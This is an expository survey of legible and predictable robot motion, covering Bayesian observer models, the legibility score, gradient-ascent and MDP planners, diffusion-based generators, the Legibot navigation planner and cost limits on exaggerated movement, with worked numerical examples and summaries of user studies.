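# Legible and communicative robot behavior in human-robot assistance

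## What makes a robot's behavior legible, and how does that differ from being predictable?

Robot behavior is legible when a person watching can infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently. Much of the research starts from a scene in which a robot arm reaches for one of two objects that stand close together on a table, say a bottle and a cup, while a person waits to pick up the other. If the arm heads straight for the bottle, it also moves roughly toward the cup for the first half of the movement, so the person has to wait to see which object it will take. If the arm first swings out to the bottle's side, its path is slightly longer, but the person can tell much earlier that it is reaching for the bottle.

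A person watching a robot arm cannot see most of what determines its movement, including which object the robot is reaching for. When the robot is there to help, it acts on a guess about what the person wants, and the person cannot see that guess or how confident the robot is in it. The arm may move toward a bottle in exactly the same way whether the robot's estimate of the probability that the person wants it is 0.95 or 0.55. The robot's abilities are hidden too. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) asked five people how HERB, a two-armed mobile robot, would reach for a bottle with another object beside it. Each expected a different movement. One person thought the hand was too big to get past the other object without knocking it over, and another expected HERB to move one joint at a time.

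### Why a helpful robot gains by informing

A trajectory is the robot's position at every moment from start to goal. A cost function gives each trajectory a number for how inefficient the observer thinks it is, and the simplest choice is the length of the path. The robot's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the person's possible goals.

In shared autonomy, a robot helps a person control it. Someone with a spinal cord injury might drive a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers from the commands which object the person wants, plans its own motion toward that object, and blends that motion with the person's commands. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, concludes that the blend should depend on the robot's confidence in its inference, the difficulty of the task and the user's preference. The robot has no goal of its own to reveal, but its motion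 can reveal what it believes the user's goal is. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that moves in order to reveal this belief.

An assistance game is a general mathematical model of help. A person and a robot share an objective and receive the same payoff, but only the person knows the objective at the start. The robot has to learn it from what the person does.

When the robot and the person share a payoff, the robot has a reason to inform the person, because anything that helps the person act better raises the robot's payoff too. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the person wanting the bottle and 0.3 to the cup, and that fetching the wrong object would waste ten seconds. A movement that shows early that the robot is reaching for the bottle takes half a second longer, but it lets the person object in time to save eight of those ten seconds. The expected saving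 is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 seconds, which exceeds the 0.5 seconds added. With these invented numbers, the clearer movement saves time on average whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above about 6 percent. It would not be worth the extra time if the person could not correct the robot and had no other use for the information.

Showing a person what the robot has guessed about their goal is useful even when the guess is correct. In Dragan's example, two people are clearing a dinner table, and when one reaches for the empty water bottle, the other is already reaching for the plate next to it. This only works if the second person can tell from the first person's motion that they are reaching for the bottle.

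### Functional, predictable and legible motion

Most robot motion is functional, meaning that it reaches the goal and avoids collisions but is planned without considering an observer. This suits an industrial arm that packs parts or a vacuum cleaner that works in an empty room. Many functional planners build paths from random samples, so an arm may take a different route to the same bottle each time. Dragan distinguishes this from consistent motion, which also ignores observers but is similar for similar problems. Planners that minimize an objective function produce consistent motion, so if the bottle moves a centimeter, the path changes only a little.

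Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer would expect once they know the goal. It is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the right goal from it. Dragan and Srinivasa compare the two to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand, with little effort, and anyone who knows them would expect it to look that way. When they write for a stranger, they form each letter carefully, which makes the page easier to read but different from what a friend would expect to find in the diary.

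For a long time, roboticists mostly treated legibility as a result of predictability, assuming that if a robot moves as people expect, they will understand what it is doing. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that the two properties are different and often conflict, and supported this with an experiment in which people watched both kinds of motion. Also in 2013, Lichtenthäler and Kirsch explicitly combined the two, proposing a definition that required legible motion to both express intent and match expectation.

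Legibility and predictability depend on two inferences that run in opposite directions. The psychologists Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *‘Obsessed with goals’*, illustrate both with someone making coffee. An observer who sees a person busy with the coffee things infers the goal from the action and expects a cup of coffee to follow. An observer who already knows that the person wants coffee infers the actions from the goal and expects her to fetch water, heat it and put coffee in a container. Motion is legible when it helps an observer infer the goal, and predictable when it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect.

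Csibra and Gergely call both inferences inverse problems, meaning that the evidence leaves too many solutions open. Someone who wants coffee could begin by planting a coffee bush. Someone who pours water from a bottle into a cup might want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water. People settle such questions instantly, so they must be bringing in assumptions. Csibra and Gergely examine three candidates. An observer may recall what an action led to before, which is fast but fails for an action she has never seen. She may ask what goal she would have if she moved that way, which works poorly for an actor with a different body. Or she may assume that actors are efficient and ask which end state the movement would bring about with the least effort, given the obstacles.

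This last assumption, which psychologists call the principle of rational action, is the one that also applies to machines. Csibra and Gergely cite experiments in which infants applied it to people, puppets, robots and geometric shapes. But an observer needs to know an actor's limits to judge what would be efficient for it. The five people had this problem with HERB because each had a different idea of how far it could reach.

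Predictability covers more than a robot's choice of route. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that abrupt replanning, jitter and implausible recoveries can violate an observer's expectations even when the goal is obvious. When researchers study whole plans rather than single movements, they call a plan explicable if it matches or comes close to one the observer would expect.

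### A model of the observer

To plan a legible movement, a robot needs an observer model, which describes how a person infers goals from the robot's actions. Dragan and colleagues built such a model from the efficiency assumption, and Dragan and Srinivasa developed it further.

The observer expects the robot to keep its cost C low. On this assumption the most predictable trajectory to a goal is simply the cheapest one. But nobody is astonished when an arm strays a centimeter from the best path, so the model treats the robot as noisily rational: cheaper trajectories are exponentially more probable, yet the robot may not take the cheapest. For a trajectory ξ,

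P(ξ) ∝ exp(−C(ξ)).

Each additional unit of cost divides the probability by e, about 2.7. Dragan's thesis justifies this exponential form by assuming only that the observer expects the robot's trajectories to have some average cost. Many probability distributions satisfy this assumption. The one with maximum entropy, which adds the fewest further assumptions, is proportional to exp(−λC), where λ sets how strictly the observer expects efficiency. Dragan then rescales C to include λ, which leaves exp(−C).

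Now the robot has moved from its start S to its present position Q, and the observer has seen this part of the trajectory. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal G:

P(G | motion so far) ∝ P(motion so far | G) · P(G).

P(G) is the prior, the probability the observer gives to the goal before the robot moves. It can be equal for all goals, or it can reflect the context, for instance that the robot has just put down a bottle opener. The other factor is the share of all the trajectories from S to G, counted by their probability, that begin with the motion the observer has seen:

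P(motion so far | G) = exp(−C(motion so far)) · [sum of exp(−C) over all paths from Q to G] / [sum of exp(−C) over all paths from S to G].

(The sums are really integrals, since the paths form a continuum.)

A computer can work these sums out exactly for a point moving on a small grid, but an arm with many joints requires too much computation, so the model uses Laplace's method to approximate them. Most of each sum comes from the lowest-cost path and its close neighbors, so the cost near that path can be approximated by a quadratic function. Its slope is zero at the lowest-cost path, and the sum becomes a Gaussian integral whose value is exp(−cost of the lowest-cost path) times a factor that depends on how sharply the cost curves there. If C is itself quadratic, the curvature is constant, and Dragan and Srinivasa treat the factor as a constant that doesn't affect the comparison between goals.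 Their running example uses a quadratic cost, half the squared speed added up over the movement, for which the lowest-cost trajectory is a straight line at constant speed.

Write V_G(Q) for the cheapest cost of getting from Q to goal G. The two sums become exp(−V_G(Q)) and exp(−V_G(S)). The cost of the motion so far is the same whichever goal the robot has, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. What remains is short:

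P(G | motion so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)).

The exponent is the robot's progress toward G, or how much easier G has become to reach since the start. An observer who follows this rule favors the goal toward which the robot has made the most progress. Because of the cancellation, this observer assigns the same probabilities whether the robot went directly to Q or looped around the table twice first, whereas a real person would suspect a fault after the loops. This is one reason why planners limit exaggeration.

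The legibility score adds up these probabilities over the whole movement. It takes the probability of the true goal at every moment t and averages it, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | motion up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with for example f(t) = T − t,

where T is the duration of the movement. The score lies between 0 and 1. The weights are there because every movement that ends at the bottle reveals its goal in the end, and the information is worth most while the person can still use it. The formula has lasted well. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses the same probabilities and the same score, with the length of the trajectory as cost. Path length is not quadratic, so the constant factor in Laplace's method is then only a convenience.

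### Two goals on a table

In this example, the cost is path length and the two goals have equal prior probability. The arm starts at (0, 0). The true goal is at (3, 10) and the other goal is at (−3, 10), so both are 10.44 units from the start.

On the straight path, the arm passes through (1.2, 4) two fifths of the way along. That point is 6.26 units from the true goal and 7.32 from the other. The robot has moved 4.18 units closer to the true goal and 3.12 closer to the other, a difference of 1.06. With two goals and equal priors, the probability of the true goal is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.06)), or about 0.74. A detour through (3, 4) gives the true goal a higher probability, as the table shows.

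| | Straight path, at (1.2, 4) | Detour, at (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance left to the true goal | 6.26 | 6.00 |
| Distance left to the other goal | 7.32 | 8.49 |
| Probability of the true goal | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Length of the whole path | 10.44 | 11.00 |
| Legibility score at constant speed | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The detour is about 5 percent longer. Comparing these two points slightly favors the detour, because the arm travels 5 units to reach (3, 4) but only 4.18 to reach (1.2, 4) on the direct path. After 4.18 units on the detour, the probability is about 0.88, still well above the direct path's 0.74.

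An observer who already knows the goal ranks the two paths in the opposite order. The detour's cost is 0.56 units higher, so this observer finds it only exp(−0.56) = 0.57 times as probable as the straight path. The same swing to the right makes the arm's goal easier to infer and its motion less expected, because legibility depends on how probable the goal is given the trajectory, while predictability depends on how probable the trajectory is given the goal. The swing is somewhat improbable for a robot reaching for the object on the right and far more improbable for one reaching for the object on the left, and only this comparison matters for legibility. Dragan notes that a planner meant to convey a goal searches among trajectories but has to judge each one by how the observer will divide probability among the goals.

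A longer path is not necessarily clearer. If the arm goes straight up to (0, 4), midway between the two directions, and then turns toward (3, 10), the path is 2.6 percent longer than the straight one, yet after four units of travel the probability of the true goal is still 0.5. The expected path therefore falls between the most ambiguous and the most legible paths. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) treats legibility as a spectrum. Its motion generator takes a setting from −1 for the most ambiguous movement, through 0 for the predictable one, to 1 for the most legible.

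The exact figures depend on the unit of length, so they deserve some caution. If the observer expected stricter efficiency, so that every unit of distance counted double, the straight path would give 0.89 at (1.2, 4) instead of 0.74. If the table were smaller and every distance were halved, it would give only 0.63. Dragan and Srinivasa observed this effect in their own example: when the robot reaches for something nearby, its motion has to convey the goal more clearly, because going for the wrong object would still require so little movement. The two paths in the example keep the same order under these changes, but the probabilities mean little until someone has fitted the cost function to real observers.

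### When the two properties coincide

Whether the arm's most predictable path is also its most legible depends on where the goals are. The observer's evidence for the true goal over another grows with the arm's progress toward the true goal minus its progress toward the other. If the two goals are in exactly opposite directions, each unit of travel straight toward one brings the arm a unit closer to it and a unit farther from the other. That is a difference of 2 per unit, and no other direction gives more, so in this case the straight path is both the most predictable and the most legible.

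In the worked example, the goals lie about 33 degrees apart as seen from the start. The first unit of straight travel brings the arm 1 unit closer to the true goal and 0.83 units closer to the wrong one, a difference of 0.17. A unit of travel directly to the right brings the arm only 0.29 units closer to the true goal but takes it the same distance away from the other, which raises the difference to 0.57. More generally, when path length is the cost and the goals are equally distant, a straight start provides a fraction sin(θ/2) of the evidence that the most informative direction would, where θ is the angle between the goals. This fraction is 100 percent at 180 degrees, 71 percent at 90 degrees and 29 percent in the example.

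Strictly, then, legibility and predictability coincide only when the goals are in opposite directions. In practice they coincide at smaller angles too, because a detour adds little once the observer is nearly certain of the goal. For example, if two goals are at right angles and each ten units away, the straight path gives the true goal a probability of 0.99 after four units. Walls can have the same effect as distance. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) describes a corridor where the efficient path toward one end is incompatible with the other end, so the predictable motion is also the most legible.

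The older assumption probably seemed safe because, in an uncluttered room, moving as people expect usually does make the goal clear. The assumption fails where objects are close together, as they are most of the time on dinner tables and workbenches. Dragan and Srinivasa found that the optimal amount of exaggeration increases as two candidate goals get closer together.

Adding a third goal can make the most legible path the predictable one again. Suppose the true goal is a third object at (0, 10), between the other two. Swinging to either side would now suggest the object on that side, so the best the arm can do is go straight ahead. At (0, 4), two fifths of the way, the probability of the middle goal has risen only from one in three to about 0.40, so an observer should still think the arm is more likely to be heading for one of the other objects. One unit to the right of that point, the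 probability is 0.37, and the object on the right becomes the most likely of the three. Dragan and Srinivasa also found, using their optimizer, that the most legible trajectory to the middle goal was the predictable one.

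## How does a robot work out a legible movement or plan?

The legibility score rates a given trajectory, so to move legibly, a robot still has to find one that scores well. It can't try them all, because even a 100-point path for a seven-joint arm has 700 numbers to choose.

### Climbing the legibility score

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, solved this problem with gradient ascent. Their planner starts with the most predictable trajectory, which it stores as a row of waypoints. For each waypoint it calculates which small shift would raise the score most. It then moves all the waypoints a little and repeats:

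new trajectory = old trajectory + (1/η) · M⁻¹ · (gradient of the legibility score).

A larger value of η means a smaller step. The matrix M spreads each shift over the rest of the trajectory, so the path bends smoothly without a kink at one point.

With two equally likely goals, the gradient at a waypoint Q is proportional to

f(t) · P(1 − P) · [slope of V_other at Q − slope of V_true at Q],

where P is the probability the observer gives to the true goal at that moment. If the cost is quadratic, the difference in brackets always points from the wrong object toward the right one. In the earlier example, with objects at (3, 10) and (−3, 10), that means directly to the right at every waypoint. The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 when the observer gives both goals even odds and only 0.07 once P has reached 0.92, so the push is strongest where the observer is most in doubt. The weights f(t) strengthen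 it early in the movement. Since the start and the end stay where they are, the hand swings out to the right and then comes back to the object.

Animators call this effect exaggeration and count it among the twelve principles of animation. Dragan and Srinivasa's optimization produced it without their programming it in.

The push weakens as P approaches 1 but never reaches zero, so the planner would keep widening the swing indefinitely. Dragan and Srinivasa prevent this by limiting the trajectory's cost.

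Gradient ascent only takes steps that improve the legibility score, so it can stop at a local peak and miss a higher one. Suppose a vase stands in front of the two objects and the predictable path passes to the left of it. The most legible path may pass to the right, but small shifts would have to take the arm through the vase to get there. Dragan and Srinivasa often got different results from different starting trajectories when there were obstacles, and they point out that the score can have several peaks even with a quadratic cost. A planner can start from several trajectories and keep the best result, but this multiplies the computing time.

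Computing time is already a problem in cluttered scenes. At each step, the planner needs V_G, the lowest cost of reaching a goal, for every waypoint and every candidate goal. If the cost is quadratic, there is a formula for V_G, and the planner runs in real time even for a whole arm. If the cost includes obstacles, there is usually no formula, and finding V_G at a single waypoint means solving a separate motion planning problem. With 100 waypoints, three candidate objects and 1,000 steps, the planner would have to solve 300,000 of these problems. Extra joints make each one harder, because the number of possible arm positions grows exponentially with the number of joints. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest approximating V_G and note that the approximation only has to be good enough for legibility. An approximation that ignores whole parts of the cost could be far from the true V_G and still produce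 much the same trajectory.

They tested the planner on 297 people, each of whom watched one of seven trajectories of a simulated point robot and stopped the video when they knew its goal. The five trajectories from planners with fairly loose cost limits were all significantly more legible than the predictable trajectory. This is good evidence for the method, but the test covered only a point on a screen with two possible goals.

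People who want to show what they are reaching for may change their timing and grip rather than exaggerate the movement. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles standing 5 cm apart. In one condition an experimenter ignored them, and in the other they tried to show him their target by movement alone. When trying to show their target, they hardly exaggerated, but they took longer (750 milliseconds on average, compared with 650) and opened the hand earlier. Many also changed their grip, for example by taking the farther bottle from above.

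Kebüde and colleagues then gave these cues to a simulated arm and had 30 people guess its target from videos. The score was the fraction of the video that a person watched before guessing correctly, with 1 for a wrong guess, so lower is better. Without any cues, the score was 0.53. A wide swing alone raised it to 0.63, while slower motion with a changed grip lowered it to 0.46 and all four cues together lowered it to 0.44. Part of the gain from slower motion may be an artifact, since a longer video makes the same guessing time a smaller fraction. The swing was also at a disadvantage, because viewers saw it on a flat screen from one angle and it copied one person's movement instead of coming from an optimizer. Still, a robot can't count on a sideways swing being readable from every viewpoint.

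### Plans made of separate steps

A robot clearing a kitchen has to decide how to move and which action to take, such as fetching, washing or stacking. Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward. A policy gives an action for every state, and the optimal policy yields the most reward on average.

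A robot can sometimes move more legibly without taking a longer path. Suppose a robot on a grid starts at (0, 0) and wants the apple at (2, 4), while another apple lies at (−2, 4). It needs two steps right and four steps up, in any order, so there are 15 shortest paths. Suppose also that the observer model from before measures paths by their number of steps. If the robot goes up first, the observer still considers both apples equally likely after four steps. If it goes right first, the probability of the true apple is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88 after one step and 0.98 after two. An ordinary planner ranks these paths equally because they are the same length.

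More often, the robot has to give up some efficiency to be legible. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) illustrates this with a foraging game in which the agent wants a golden apple. The optimal route is direct and passes close to other apples, while the legible route stays as far from them as possible.

The grid example was easy to compute because the robot always moved where it meant to go, so the observer's belief depended only on the robot's position. If the wheels sometimes slip, an attempted step to the right is evidence even when the robot fails to move. The belief then depends on everything the robot has tried, and the planner can no longer treat two histories that end on the same square as the same state. With four actions, there are about a million possible ten-step sequences. Miura and Zilberstein's observer-aware Markov decision process covers this general case and allows the reward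 to depend on the observer's belief as well as the state. In MacNally and colleagues' transparent planning, the robot's task is to convey its goal.

*Guess what I'm doing* (2022) introduces PoL-MDP, a method that handles uncertain outcomes and is meant to stay computationally manageable. Its tests include simulated scenarios of varying complexity and a user study with a mobile robot.

The observer may also see only part of what the robot does. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) uses a maze in which the observer can see just three cells. The planner has to work out what the observer will see and when, because a detour through the hidden corridors would not help the observer. In simulation, its policies scored significantly better than ordinary optimal policies, which head for the goal without first informing the observer. But rewarding legibility also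 caused a problem. Once an early move had convinced the observer, the remaining rewards became so small that the solver had trouble finding a policy that finished the task.

An agent can learn legible behavior by trial and error if its training objective includes a legibility term. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) adds such a term, using an observer model that compares the agent's policy with policies for other intentions. With a moderate weight on this term, the agent moved more legibly without earning less reward, and its trajectories curved much like those in earlier work on legible planning. The method refers to regions that give reward and doesn't need a final goal state, so it also suits tasks that never end, such as patrolling a building.

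Sometimes the person knows the robot's goal and needs to know how it will get there. If a robot and a person are clearing a table together, it is obvious that everything has to go, and the useful information is what the robot will pick up next. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018), Fisac and colleagues define a plan's t-predictability as

P(remaining actions | start, goal, first t actions).

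Suppose a robot has to collect three cups that stand in a row, a meter apart. If it takes the middle cup first, both ways of continuing take 3 meters, so an observer has only a 0.5 probability of predicting the rest correctly. If it starts with the left cup, it can take the other two in order, which takes 2 meters, or go to the far cup first and come back, which takes 3. A noisily rational observer then gives the orderly continuation a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73. The planner searches for a beginning and a remainder together, so that an observer can predict the remainder from the beginning. Legible planning is simpler in one respect, because the goal to convey is already fixed.

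### Learning from people who watch

All of these planners depend on an assumption about the cost function or set of policies the observer has in mind. Another approach is to learn from people what they find legible.

The most direct way for a robot to find legible movements is to test them on people. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *SLOT-V*, describe earlier work by Busch and colleagues (2017) in which a robot varies its movement and an observer guesses the goal. The robot receives more reward for faster correct guesses and gradually favors the movements that earned it. This method requires a person for every round of training but no theory of how people infer goals.

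Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2020) replace that person with a neural network, which takes the beginning of an arm movement and predicts which goal an observer would expect. A second network plans the motion and receives one reward for completing the task and another, based on the predictor's output, for being legible. Training can then run without anyone watching, but the predictor's accuracy limits how legible the planner can become. The planner might also find movements whose goals the predictor identifies correctly but people don't.

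Most learned methods learn a policy, and *SLOT-V* objects that a policy trained on one arrangement of objects is hard to transfer to an environment the robot hasn't seen. SLOT-V instead learns the observer model from robot trajectories that people have labeled, and plans in a separate step. This seems more sensible, since how people judge movements should change less from one arrangement to another than the right movement does.

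Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from examples of behavior, so nobody has to write it by hand. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2025) apply it in *Automate Legibility through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to agents whose reward-maximizing policies leave people unable to tell what the agents intend.

### Diffusion models

Since 2024, researchers have also produced legible motion with diffusion models, which are also used to generate images. During training, a program adds random noise to example motions and a neural network learns to estimate that noise. To generate a new motion, the model starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step. This works well when the examples differ. If half of them go left around an obstacle and half go right, a diffusion model can produce either path, while a simpler model may average them into a path that hits the obstacle.

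A plain diffusion model reproduces the whole range of its examples, legible or not. Legibility Diffuser (2024) adds a guidance term that steers the trajectory away from the wrong object during generation, so it favors the most legible examples. Someone has to tune the guidance strength by hand.

Shi and colleagues, whose generator has the dial from −1 to 1, labeled every training example for legibility using a simpler observer than the one in the previous section. It puts a bell curve around each goal and measures only how close the robot is to each. In the example with two objects at the same height, the result depends only on how far the hand is to one side, not on how far forward it has moved.

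A program generates the smooth curves that Shi and colleagues use as examples, then ranks the curves for each target from −1 (least legible) to 1 (most legible). They treat the middle of the ranking, a setting of 0, as the predictable motion, though it isn't necessarily the most direct path. One diffusion model turns the chosen setting into a path of eight waypoints, and a second turns the path into robot actions.

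The new method adds control over how legible a movement is, but at its most legible setting it performed about as well as Legibility Diffuser. Shi and colleagues measured legibility by the movement's distance from the wrong object, giving more weight to the early part of the movement. For one target in their three-dimensional test, the plain diffusion model scored 3.05, Legibility Diffuser 3.85, the new method 3.88 and the most legible training example 3.94. Every method reached the target every time.

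In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues have the robot choose between legible and efficient movement based on the scene. The robot draws an imaginary ellipse around the line from its hand to the goal. If another object lies inside the ellipse, the robot treats the scene as ambiguous and moves legibly. Otherwise it takes an efficient path.

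They trained a base model on 200 demonstrations and then froze it. Two small add-on networks steer it, one trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. Both measures in the table below come from simulated reaching with a robot arm, and higher values are better. Separation is the distance from the wrong object, again with more weight on the early part of the movement.

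| | Separation, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, ambiguous scene | Separation, clear scene | Efficiency, clear scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Style-conditioned model | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Legibility Diffuser stays farthest from the wrong object but wastes effort when the goal is already obvious. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues combine the two measures into one score that gives separation more weight when the objects are close together. Legibility Diffuser scores slightly higher than their new model in ambiguous scenes (0.61 to 0.58) and much lower in clear ones (0.43 to 0.74). The result in clear scenes is not surprising, because the combined score favors the switching that the new model was built to do. The team also had to rebuild Legibility Diffuser because its code wasn't available.

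The model takes about 5 seconds to generate a trajectory, which is fine for an arm that plans before it moves but too slow for one that has to react to a person's hand. It also ran on a real arm, but neither this comparison nor the one by Shi and colleagues involved human observers. Both show that the robot keeps away from the wrong object, but not whether people recognize the goal sooner. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also acknowledge that their model is unlikely to produce motions more legible than the best of its training examples, a limit that gradient ascent on the score doesn't have.

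### Robots that replan as they move

In a restaurant, people turn their heads and walk into the robot's path, so a legible trajectory can be out of date within seconds. Shared autonomy has the same problem because the user's commands keep changing the movement, so *Legible Shared Autonomy* scores single actions instead of whole trajectories.

Mobile robots usually navigate with a local planner, which repeatedly plans only the next stretch of the route. *Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) adds legibility to such a planner. It first plans the ordinary path to each person the robot might be approaching and treats these paths as what an observer would expect. It then plans again, penalizing movement in the same direction as the paths to other people and rewarding movement in the same direction as the path to the target person. The planner ignores parts of the route outside the target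 person's field of view, which it assumes is 120 degrees wide, and another penalty encourages the robot to stay inside it.

Legibot measures the similarity of two directions of travel by the cosine of the angle between them. In the earlier two-goal example, without Legibot's distance weights, heading straight for the true goal gives a net bonus of 0.17 per step, and heading directly to the right gives 0.57. These values equal the evidence per unit of travel under the full observer model, so with two goals and straight paths, Legibot finds the most informative direction without calculating V_G.

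The shortcut is less reliable with more goals, because the penalties add up. If the true goal is the middle one of three, driving straight toward it incurs a net penalty of 0.96 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.92 per step, while driving backward gives a reward of 0.92. Only the ordinary penalty for being far from the goal keeps the robot from reversing away from all three tables. With the full observer model, the robot drives straight ahead. Amirian and colleagues report a related problem, in which the robot zigzags to keep its path from resembling the wrong ones, and they leave open how to balance the weights.

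Each scene in their user study had only two people. The 132 participants watched videos of a simulated Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, and said whom it was approaching at the end of each of the first three quarters of the route. Their answers were scored from 0 to 1, with more weight given to early answers. The confidence interval was 0.75 to 0.85 for Legibot and 0.5 to 0.6 for the ordinary planner. Legibot's advantage came from the first half of the route. By the third quarter, participants did about equally well with both planners. Amirian and colleagues also ran the system in a laboratory on a real Pepper, to which they had added a better camera, a laser scanner and a faster computer.

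| Method | Input | What it optimizes | Speed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, Dragan and Srinivasa | Start, goals, cost function | Legibility score, up to a cost limit | Real time if V_G has a formula | 297 people, videos of a point robot |
| PoL-MDP, *Guess what I'm doing* | Markov decision process, possible goals | Legibility of a policy | Designed to stay manageable under uncertainty | Simulations and a user study with a mobile robot |
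| Diffusion with a dial, Shi and colleagues | Ranked example curves, goal, chosen setting | Match to the chosen legibility | Not reported | Simulated reaching, no observers |
| Style-conditioned diffusion, Jacquet Crétides and colleagues | 200 demonstrations, positions of the objects | Legible or efficient style, depending on the scene | About 5 seconds per trajectory | Simulation and a real arm, no observers |
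| Legibot, Amirian and colleagues | Positions of people and obstacles, direction of the observer's head | Ordinary navigation cost, similarity to expected paths, visibility | Replans while driving | 132 people, videos of a simulated robot |

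## How much efficiency should a robot give up to be legible?

Maximizing only the legibility score puts no limit on how much a planner exaggerates the robot's motion. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that with two goals and a quadratic cost function, the trajectory's cost can become arbitrarily high, making the motion arbitrarily unexpected.

With a quadratic cost, at any given moment each extra unit of sideways swing multiplies the observer's odds on the true goal by the same factor, while the added cost grows with the square of the swing. In the table below, which uses invented figures, the straight path gives odds of 2 to 1 early in the movement, each unit of swing multiplies those odds by ten, and the first unit adds one unit of cost.

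| Sideways swing | Odds on the true goal | Probability | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 1 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 to 1 | 0.952 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 to 1 | 0.995 | 4 |
| 3 | 2,000 to 1 | 0.9995 | 9 |

The probability rises in every row, so a planner that maximizes only that probability will always widen the swing. The first unit of swing raises the probability by 0.29 and the cost by one unit, while the third raises the probability by less than 0.005 and the cost by five units.

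The observer model also fails when the robot's path swings wide. It divides all its probability between the two objects on the table, so it can't represent a person who thinks the robot is heading for neither. Real people may conclude that the robot is malfunctioning or doing something else.

### The trust region

Dragan and Srinivasa therefore proposed a trust region, which limits the trajectory's cost:

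C(ξ) ≤ β.

While the cost is below β, the planner takes its usual steps to increase the legibility score. Once the cost reaches β, it removes the part of each step that would raise the cost further. This amounts to increasing legibility − λC, where the planner recalculates λ at every step to keep the cost at β.

The test of the planner on 297 people also tested this limit. Dragan and Srinivasa had recruited 320 people online, then removed incomplete data and anyone who failed an attention question. They used seven 28-second videos, one showing the predictable trajectory and six showing trajectories planned with β set to 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320. A wrong guess scored zero, and a correct guess scored more the earlier it came. Dragan and Srinivasa expected legibility to rise with β at first and then fall.

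The rise in scores was clear. The five trajectories that scored higher than the predictable one were those with β of 20 or more, and β accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores. The mean score was highest at β = 40 and did not fall significantly after that. However, the data ruled out only a drop of more than 2.81 points between β = 40 and β = 320, and did so just barely (p = 0.05). Legible and predictable motion differed by about one point in another experiment in the same paper that used the same kind of score, so the test could have missed a drop that mattered.

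The spread of the scores also suggested that, with a very large β, people tended either to stop the video almost immediately or to wait until the end. The score therefore gave little information about whether the middle of the movement was readable.

In a follow-up, Dragan and Srinivasa showed each of 90 people the first half of one of three trajectories: the predictable one, β = 40 or β = 320. People guessed the goal and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, with confidence in a wrong guess counting against the trajectory. This score was highest at β = 40. The paper prints p = 0.45 for the post-hoc comparison, but this is probably a misprint, because the reported test statistic, t(57) = 2.43, corresponds to about 0.02 before any correction. The clearest difference was that people who saw the β = 320 trajectory believed much more strongly that the robot was going for neither object (p < 0.001).

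So the evidence for an upper limit comes mostly from the follow-up, and more from people's doubts than from their speed. The best value of 40 also doesn't carry over to other robots or tables. Suppose β is 40 and the straight path uses 36 units, leaving 4 for the swing. If every distance is halved and the duration stays the same, the straight path uses only 9 units, leaving 31. The arm could then swing almost three times as far on a table half the size. The limit may also depend on who is moving, and Dragan and Srinivasa suggest a smaller β for human movements because people have strong expectations of how other people move.

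### Three ways of setting the balance

A hard bound like β requires knowing the cost function the observer has in mind and how much cost the observer will tolerate. With two goals, a wider swing always raises the score, so the planner tends to use the full allowance. In the table above, a limit of 4 added units produces a swing of 2. If the objects were farther apart and the straight path already gave odds of 200 to 1, the planner would still swing by 2 units, which would raise the probability only from 0.995 to 0.99995. Dragan and Srinivasa leave open how to find β, but they suggest learning it from the user or setting it by how ambiguous the scene is. The second option would prevent this waste.

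A weighted sum instead subtracts a penalty for the detour from the probability. If the penalty is 0.05 per unit of cost, the best row in the table is a swing of 1, with a total of 0.952 − 0.05 = 0.902. In the clearer scene, the best choice is not to swing at all. The penalty is hard to set because the task doesn't determine how much probability a second or a meter is worth. A penalty that is too low also allows swings that people no longer believe, so a planner may need a hard bound as well.

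In practice, developers tune the weights by hand. Amirian and colleagues add separately weighted similarity and visibility terms to a task cost that is already a weighted sum of distance to the goal, clearance from obstacles, smoothness and speed. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, a robot and a person repeatedly passed each other in a hallway, and the researchers tuned each of the robot's controllers separately. The experiment also shows that a legibility term can reward the robot for conveying the wrong information. The robot and the person settled how to pass no earlier when the robot was rewarded for making its destination clear than when it had no legibility term, because the person needed to know which side the robot would take.

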